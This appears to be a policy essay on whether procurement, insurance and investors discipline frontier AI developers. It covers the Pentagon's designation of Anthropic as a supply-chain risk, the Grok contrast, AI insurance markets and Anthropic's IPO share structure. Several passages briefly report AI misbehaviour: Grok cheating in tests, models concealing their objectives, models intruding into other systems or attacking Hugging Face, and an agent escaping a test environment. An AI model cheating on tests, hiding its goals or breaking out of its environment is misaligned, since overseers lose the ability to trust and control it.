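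The Pentagon mainly argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere during a war. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either limit. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

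Anthropic answered that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how far AI could extend surveillance. The company also had no technical means of enforcing its limits, because once the military installs a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court, saying that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

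The Pentagon had a reasonable case for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat, since Hegseth had threatened that same week to force the company to keep supplying Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, without requiring an adversary.

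On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims under the first law and the Constitution. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no authority under the law to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and based its case on its lack of trust in the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

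On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains the reasoning. It was published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive, so only Anthropic's actions mattered. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk just by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

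The majority also found no constitutional violation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation, describing the likely harm as financial and limited to one company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The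 request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

If the September ruling stands, a developer that openly limits how the military can use its model risks exclusion for doing so. Anthropic's two limits came from its own usage policy, not from any of the main voluntary standards. But a government could put similar pressure on a developer that withheld a model under its Seoul commitments. That pressure would raise C in the rough test, the cost of complying with a standard.

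### How other customers reacted

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue as of late May. The ban on contractors put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement.

Within days, the Treasury and several other departments had cut off or suspended access to Claude. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

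These customers were reacting to fear of the government, not to a safety failure. Banks similarly fear their own regulators when they tighten checks on a country that the Financial Action Task Force has listed. The episode shows how quickly a public designation can spread through private contracts when the state backs it, even if the designation has nothing to do with the product's safety.

The reaction was still limited. Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, which reduced the immediate damage. News reports in April indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. But Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

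Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing describes possible harm, and companies have legal reasons to make such warnings broad, so it is not evidence of how many sales Anthropic lost.

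Customers had another reason to be nervous about Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline. This was an export control, which a government can impose even on companies it doesn't buy from, although Roytburg treats it as a second blacklisting.

### Why Grok had an easier path

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Six days later the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

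In September 2025 GSA made Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents each. Around the new year, X users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January 2026, while the scandal was unfolding, Hegseth announced that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks. By late February xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms for classified systems.

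| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
| What caused controversy | Two limits on military use | Antisemitic posts and sexualised images |
| Response to "all lawful uses" | Refused | Accepted |
| Position with the Pentagon in early March 2026 | Designated a supply-chain risk | Cleared the way for use on classified systems |

Officials could partly defend the purchase. xAI blamed the July posts on a change to the software around the model, so an agency might have expected its own version to behave differently. An analyst summarising documents also has little use for Grok's image generator. And buying from several developers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them.

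Even so, the contrast suggests that the Pentagon cared much more about control over the product than about a developer's safety record. The rules for civilian agencies would not have changed the outcome either. The December 2025 memo covers truthfulness and neutrality, not sexual images, and it exempts national security systems. Grok 4.7 later cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests, but no federal rule sets a maximum rate of cheating.

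### Writing audits into government contracts

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for sensitive uses. Because the audits would cover the whole company, they could benefit people who never use the government's version of a product.

FedRAMP is a workable precedent. Companies that want to sell cloud services to the government already undergo outside security assessments, and agencies can reuse the results. A similar rule for AI could require an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, before any agency buys a frontier model, and at AAL-2 for sensitive work.

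An audit could have settled part of the Anthropic dispute. Michael's memo raised the possibility of hidden "backdoors", and an auditor with enough access could investigate whether a company can reach a model after delivery. However, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new Claude model before its use, and this did not prevent the designation. The dispute was also about whether a supplier should have a say in how the military uses its product, which no audit can settle.

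The Grok case shows a different weakness, because officials did not need an auditor to learn of failures that had made headlines around the world. An audit would have helped only if a bad result had blocked the purchase, so an audit rule would need a minimum standard and strict limits on who could waive it. Even then, the rule might not cover the Pentagon, since the government often exempts national security systems from its purchasing rules.

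Civilian agencies have less financial leverage over developers than their size suggests. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to the government for $1 per agency. A developer that lost such a deal because it failed an audit would give up almost no immediate revenue, though it might lose prestige and more lucrative work later. An audit requirement would put more pressure on developers if it also covered contractors that use frontier models in government projects.

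Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks when they buy from frontier developers. A purchasing officer would find it easier to check for a policy than to judge a technical audit, but developers could meet the requirement only if insurers were willing to cover them.

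## Whether insurers can price or refuse unsafe developers

An insurer has a more direct interest than most customers in whether a company is careful, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. It can charge careless companies more, attach conditions to their policies or refuse to cover them. Legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance" when insurers use these tools to make policyholders more careful. There are early signs of it among companies that sell products built on AI models, but very few among frontier developers.

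### How a premium can pay for a safety measure

Suppose a company sells AI agents that handle orders and refunds for retailers, and it wants $50 million of liability cover. The insurer assesses the applicant, usually with a questionnaire and sometimes by testing the agents. It then sets a premium and conditions, such as a rule that a person must approve large refunds. It may inspect the company during the year. It investigates any claim and can refuse to pay if the company broke the conditions. At renewal, it sets a new price based on what it has learned.

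The insurer needs these tools partly because a company that is insured against accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. To reduce it, most policies also have a deductible, the first part of any loss that the company must pay itself.

Suppose the agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year, and the insurer charges twice that to cover its costs and the risk of a bad year. A new control would cost the company $400,000 a year and halve the chance of the loss. If the insurer verifies the control and still charges twice the expected loss, the premium falls from $2 million to $1 million, and the company saves $600,000 a year after paying for the control.

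Now suppose the insurer charges 1% of revenue, and the company's revenue is $200 million. The premium is again $2 million, but spending $400,000 on the control would not reduce it. Because the premium rises with sales, it discourages growth a little, but it does so equally for careful and careless companies.

A company with $50 million to lose might install the control without any insurance, since halving the risk would save it an average of $500,000 a year. A company with only $10 million would save just $100,000 a year, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to $10 million. Insurance could do the most good for the smaller company, but that company has little reason to buy a $50 million policy unless a customer or a law requires one.

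### When insurance makes companies more careful

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the damage it might cause. This is the standard example of a distortion that insurance can correct, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) adds several others. Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, so each developer does too little of it. One developer's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, but each developer would rather leave prevention to the others. Some developers may expect the government to rescue them. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters.

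If companies already took the right amount of care, insurance could only add moral hazard, but where they take too little, an insurer may improve safety. For example, an insurer that covers several developers gains from research that prevents accidents at any of them, so it has a reason to fund that research. American car insurers had a similar reason to pay for crash tests.

Trout expects insurance to add little where accidents are small or mostly hurt customers, because customers can leave. Trout expects it to add more for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this. Trout reads them as showing that insurance reduced harm from large spills and leaking storage tanks, but did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution or even made it worse.

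Whether insurers make the effort depends on four more factors. The right-hand column of the table applies Trout's factors to the market in late 2026.

| Factor | Insurers do more to prevent losses when | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | They cover a few large companies, which are cheaper to inspect than thousands of small ones | Favourable |
| Risk | A single loss could seriously hurt the insurer, and the law is clear about who pays | Mixed: losses could be enormous, but the technology changes quickly and courts have settled little |
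| Insurer | It specialises in the industry, or its policyholders own it | Unfavourable: no such insurer covers AI catastrophes |
| Market structure | One insurer dominates, so rivals cannot copy its prevention work and undercut it | Unfavourable: developers piece together ordinary policies |

Trout concludes that insurance could considerably improve safety at frontier developers, but is unlikely to unless governments require them to insure against catastrophes. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

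Part of the analysis is out of date. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most that insurers could cover for one company, might bankrupt Anthropic. Anthropic now has $131 billion in cash by Mowshowitz's figure, so it is judgment-proof only for losses well beyond what any insurer would cover. The arguments about shared reputation and overconfidence now matter more, because they do not depend on how much cash a developer has.

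### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), two experts on it, think it largely failed to improve security. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, they recall that the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them.

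The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires because testing a large company's network is slow and expensive. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and still have old accounts without it. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims predicted future ones poorly. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

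Some insurers may have made security worse by trying to limit liability. After a breach, they sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, because a court might later treat them as evidence of negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts this criticism and notes that the practice hampers learning.

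But Trout also points out that cyber insurers have become stricter. Many now continuously scan policyholders' systems for weaknesses, and they have largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' worries with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication more widely than it did, and the company agreed to the cancellation. This was enforcement, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

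The stricter rules mostly followed heavy losses. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers still paid out only about 32% of premiums in claims. An insurer with margins like that has little reason to pay for inspections. Claims then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. If AI insurers behave the same way, they may not demand much of developers until after an expensive accident.

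On balance, the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers can get companies to adopt simple controls that insurers can check, but are much worse at judging which of two companies is safer overall. An AI insurer could plausibly require that agents keep logs or that a person approve large payments. It would struggle to judge whether a developer had set the right threshold for biological risk under the Seoul commitments.

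Trout replies that even crude premiums help, because they rise as a business grows and so slow a reckless race. This is true in principle, but the effect depends on how much insurance a developer buys.

### The spread of AI exclusions

For now, many insurers are preparing to refuse AI risks rather than price them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers have filed to add AI exclusions to their policies. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026.

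Most of the filings use three standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, a company that drafts policy wording for American insurers. The forms became available in January 2026 and apply to general liability insurance, which most businesses carry. The broadest form excludes claims for injury, property damage, and defamation and similar harms arising from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only claims for defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to policies that cover a company's products and finished work. In July 2026 the office's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

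Some insurers have written their own, wider exclusions. W. R. Berkley's excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but the insurer might not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to. Most existing policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay AI claims that they never priced, which is known as silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents could be silent cover.

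Insurers have some good reasons for caution. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. One problem is that insurers cannot see how policyholders use AI. Another is the size of the possible losses, which varies so widely that the average claim is hard to estimate. Air Canada paid a customer about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong advice, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion.

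Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent. If one warehouse burns down, premiums from thousands of others pay for it. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

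An exclusion does little for safety by itself, because it treats careful and careless users of AI alike. It might help indirectly, since a bank that loses its cover has more reason to demand an indemnity from the developer. But developers commonly cap most of their liability to a customer at one year's fees, and the bank may have few other suppliers to choose from.

### Who sells dedicated cover

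A small market has grown to fill the gap in cover. TechInformed reports Aon's view that insurers are responding to AI mainly by changing policy wording and offering selective products, not by creating a broad new class of cover.

| Seller | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Since 2018, policies that pay when a model's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target |
| AXA XL | Since 2024, an addition to cyber policies for companies that develop or run their own generative models |
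| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million for poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations |
| Testudo Global | Since January 2026, cover for lawsuits against medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million for companies with certified AI agents |
| CFC | Since June 2026, explicit AI cover within seven of its existing types of insurance |

An insurer can price AI risk without decades of claims data by testing the model before agreeing to a performance target, as Munich Re does. This works best for narrow tasks with a measurable error rate, such as screening mortgage applications. It would be much harder to agree on an acceptable error rate for a risk such as a model helping terrorists.

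AIUC ties insurance cover most closely to a safety standard. Fortune (2025) reported that its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. A company must be certified to get AIUC's insurance, and outside evaluators test its agents every quarter. These tests are more frequent than the yearly checks for ISO/IEC 42001, and they cover what the product does as well as how the company manages it.

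The policyholders are companies that sell or use agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, took out a policy in February 2026. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that a small supplier would want the policy to win contracts. Large companies like Microsoft can promise to pay customers' copyright losses themselves, but a start-up's promise is worth less, so the start-up buys insurance and has to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. All three work or consult for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, though it is plausible.

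AIUC-1 certifies an agent, which may run on a frontier model from another company. The certificate is weak evidence of how well that company guards its model weights or whether it keeps its own safety commitments. Insurers could put some pressure on the model's developer by charging more for agents built on a less reliable model, because the makers of those agents might then switch to another one. Trout and colleagues suggest using test scores to set premiums, and insurers could use results like Gray Swan's cheating rates.

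However, Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude risks that they cannot yet insure, such as failures by model providers. This protects insurers from thousands of claims at once, but they would not pay for the accidents for which a frontier developer is most responsible, and so would have less reason to watch the developer.

### How little frontier developers are insured

Frontier developers can buy only modest amounts of cover for their own AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover. Kalinich, whose firm arranged the policy, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity, meaning capital they are willing to put at risk, for model providers.

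Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large as OpenAI's insurance cover. Insurance did not fully cover the settlement and probably contributed little, since CSIS says Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, and the warning is credible. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion more than they owe, according to Trout, and they need that money for hurricanes, fires and every other risk. Trout cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, insurers could pay for only a small part of the damage.

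Insurers have little leverage over the largest developers because they offer so little cover. Even at 10% of its limit, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2026. Doubling that premium would barely affect the company's decisions. If insurers refused to renew the policy, a developer with $131 billion in cash could go without it.

Developers can also insure themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for years. A captive may help with taxes and accounting, but the developer owns it, so it doesn't provide an independent assessment of the developer's safety.

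A refusal could hurt a developer more if it extended to ordinary policies. Trout notes that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell to large businesses, whose contracts often require it. If insurers withheld those policies from a developer that broke its safety commitments, its customers might be unable to renew their contracts. No insurer is publicly known to have done this, or to have made the Seoul commitments or the White House Accord a condition of cover.

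### Compulsory cover, mutuals and public backstops

Several proposals, including Weil's, would legally require developers to buy liability insurance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory cover modelled on the nuclear industry's. Such a requirement goes beyond market discipline, although insurers would still decide what to charge and which safeguards to demand.

Trout warns that requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each would achieve little. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and inspect little, while the biggest developers used captives. Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use captives, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating. With that much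 at stake, the insurer would have good reason to study the risk before an accident.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, which the company could easily afford. But Trout expects that insurers would probably not offer more than about $500 million of cover at any reasonable price. If the government required more than that, it would have to stop developers from working, weaken the requirement or force insurers into a shared pool.

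Schwarcz and Wolff's objection also applies here, since requiring insurers to sell a policy doesn't make them good at judging AI safety. They would rather have regulators directly require audits, tests and incident reports. Liability law poses another difficulty. Trout thinks insurance works best when a company is liable without proof of negligence, but Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the usual case for this kind of liability is biased because it leaves out some of the effects of expanding it.

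Trout prefers that AI developers be insured by a mutual, a company owned by its policyholders. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to buy its cover, and the institute's plant inspections affect premiums. Operators have a strong reason to police one another because a serious accident at one plant could threaten them all. An AI mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, which would ease the shortage of expertise.

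The nuclear operators created these bodies only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the bodies were backed by a federal regulator that could close plants. AI developers have had no comparable accident and have no such regulator. A mutual with so few members would also find it hard to spread the risk. If six developers each paid $200 million a year, a single $2 billion claim would use up 20 months of everyone's premiums. Members would have to share sensitive information with rivals without breaking competition law. And if courts judged negligence by what is normal in the industry, a mutual that insured the whole industry could save money by keeping its standards low. Trout acknowledges this danger for any insurer with a monopoly.

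For losses beyond what insurers and developers can pay, the remaining option is a public backstop, in which the government agrees in advance to cover part of the damage. CSIS favours a version based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-financed fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that.

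The nuclear model would need many changes to fit AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Lawmakers would also have to define which AI failures a backstop covered. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, before settling in January 2024. CSIS would therefore wait for better data on AI losses before putting a backstop into effect.

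A backstop also weakens one of Lane's conditions for market discipline, that nobody should expect a bailout. A government could charge developers according to their risk, but neither Price-Anderson nor the American terrorism insurance programme does this well. CSIS argues that if private insurers prove able to handle AI, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. This overlooks moral hazard, because a promise of public money can make developers and their insurers less careful even if the government never pays.

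## Whether investors and lenders penalise weak safety

Investors have far more money at stake in frontier developers than insurers do. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026. That is about 390 times the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI had reportedly obtained a year earlier.

Shareholders could penalise a careless developer by selling their shares, which lowers the price, or by voting against its managers. New investors can refuse to put money in. Lenders can charge higher interest or attach conditions, and credit rating agencies can lower the grade that lenders rely on. All of them need to know about the risk first, and Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows how much a developer may tell them.

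### Anthropic's warnings to investors

The risk section of the October 2026 filing runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without adequate safeguards, and that people inside the company share this concern. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. Its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Nolan adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may find it harder to measure whether they are aligned.

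Anthropic also warns that safety work may hurt its competitive position. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company's success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. In terms of the rough test, Anthropic is telling its shareholders that C, the cost of complying with a demanding standard, is very high.

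These warnings are less informative than their length suggests. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves, because a shareholder who has read about a danger can hardly claim that the company hid it. The warnings also lack probabilities. An investor learns much more from Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity than from a warning that it "could" do so. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary problems.

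Another objection is that the filing covers harm only when Anthropic might have to pay for it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to everyone else. Some of the examples are unfair to Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people but had nothing to do with the company. The basic objection is still right, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money.

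Disclosure can still give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company states in its prospectus that it follows its safety policy, and the statement is false in a way that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to mislead them. This also makes it risky for companies to be candid. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and lawyers may advise the next developer to say less.

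Anthropic's legal form adds a second route to court. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people it affects and a mission of developing AI responsibly. Delaware lets holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares sue to enforce that balance, which is about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. But courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and people who own no shares cannot bring such a case, even if a model has harmed them.

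### How share prices react to failures

A falling share price can influence managers only if they care about it. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, worth roughly $21 billion at the 20 November price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $430 million of what they plan to keep. Staff who own shares would also notice. But a low price hurts a company most when it needs to sell more shares, and Anthropic has just raised $117 billion, so it does not need to do that soon.

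Economists measure the market's reaction to an incident with an event study, which removes the part of a share's movement that the wider market explains:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

The abnormal return is R − (α + βM), where R is the share's return on the day, M is the market's, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. On 26 February 2024, for example, Alphabet fell about 4.4% amid criticism of historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini model, while the S&P 500 fell about 0.4%. If α is zero and β is one, the abnormal return was about −4%, or roughly $70 billion of market value.

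The shares recovered from this large fall within a month, and investors had probably sold because they worried that Google was falling behind in AI. A year earlier, Alphabet had lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Neither case involved a dangerous model. A one-day price move is also weak evidence, so event studies average over many incidents.

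Cyberattacks may be the best comparison. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that American companies' share prices fell significantly when attackers took customers' financial information, but other attacks had little effect. If investors treat AI incidents the same way, they will react when a model harms paying customers and mostly ignore a near miss, such as an agent that escapes a test environment and does no damage.

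The most relevant incidents of 2026 cannot settle whether investors and lenders penalise weak safety, because neither company involved had a share price to study at the time. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July, when its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions into other organisations' systems before its shares were listed.

### Why public shareholders have so few votes

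Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
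| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' control has two exceptions. If most of them cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

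Investors do not seem to mind weak voting rights. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, show that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that weak voting rights improve returns, because successful founders may be better placed to insist on control. But it suggests that developers can deny shareholders a say without much financial penalty.

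Shareholders in older technology companies can at least put proposals to a vote. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, covers proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4%, for a proposal that Amazon report on whether data centres and AI would stop it from meeting its emissions targets. A proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7%.

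Founders' votes lower these figures, since founders controlled 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. A proposal on the risks of using improperly sourced data to build AI got 12.3% at Alphabet. If the founders voted against it and everyone else took part, about 26% of the other votes were in favour. The same calculation gives 26% at Meta, but only 8% for the audit committee proposal. On these estimates, most outside votes opposed both proposals, so they would have failed even with equal voting rights. By contrast, roughly two-thirds of the outside votes at each company supported ending the founders' extra votes.

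An earlier study by the research firm Morningstar found stronger support. Across 15 AI proposals from the 2024 and 2025 voting seasons, adjusted support averaged 30%, against 16% for about 400 environmental and social proposals in 2024, according to IPE (2025), a magazine for pension funds. European asset managers backed more than three-quarters of the AI proposals on average, and American ones 30%. Among the largest American managers, BlackRock supported one proposal, while Vanguard and State Street supported none. Opponents tended to say that they already had enough information, that the company was managing the risk, or that the proposal was too prescriptive.

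Part of the later decline may come from a change in the subjects of the proposals. The four most successful in Morningstar's study concerned misinformation and targeted advertising, whereas environmental proposals became more common in 2025 and 2026. Such proposals have also fared worse across the market. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) found that no environmental or social proposal passed at any company in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, in the first half of 2026.

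A winning shareholder proposal would usually be only advisory, but elections of directors have more force. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because the big index funds supported some of its candidates. A similar campaign at Anthropic could not succeed while the founders and the trust choose all the directors.

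### The case for keeping shareholders out

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that founder control could shield long-term research from demands for quicker returns. This worry is reasonable, since BP's shareholders pressed it to cut its low-carbon spending when they wanted higher returns. Safety research is just as easy to cut because its main benefit is that accidents don't happen. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public could lead some investors to discount its shares. Directors have less reason to respond to those investors if the investors cannot remove them.

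This protects safety spending only if the people in control want to spend the money. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Elon Musk extra votes before it went public in June 2026, as the technology reporter Weinberg notes. The AI Safety Index graded Anthropic well above Meta and xAI. Founders can outvote public investors at all three companies, so their voting power doesn't explain the difference.

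Anthropic's trust is meant to be a further safeguard, because its trustees choose most of the directors and own no shares in the company. But Mowshowitz describes it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

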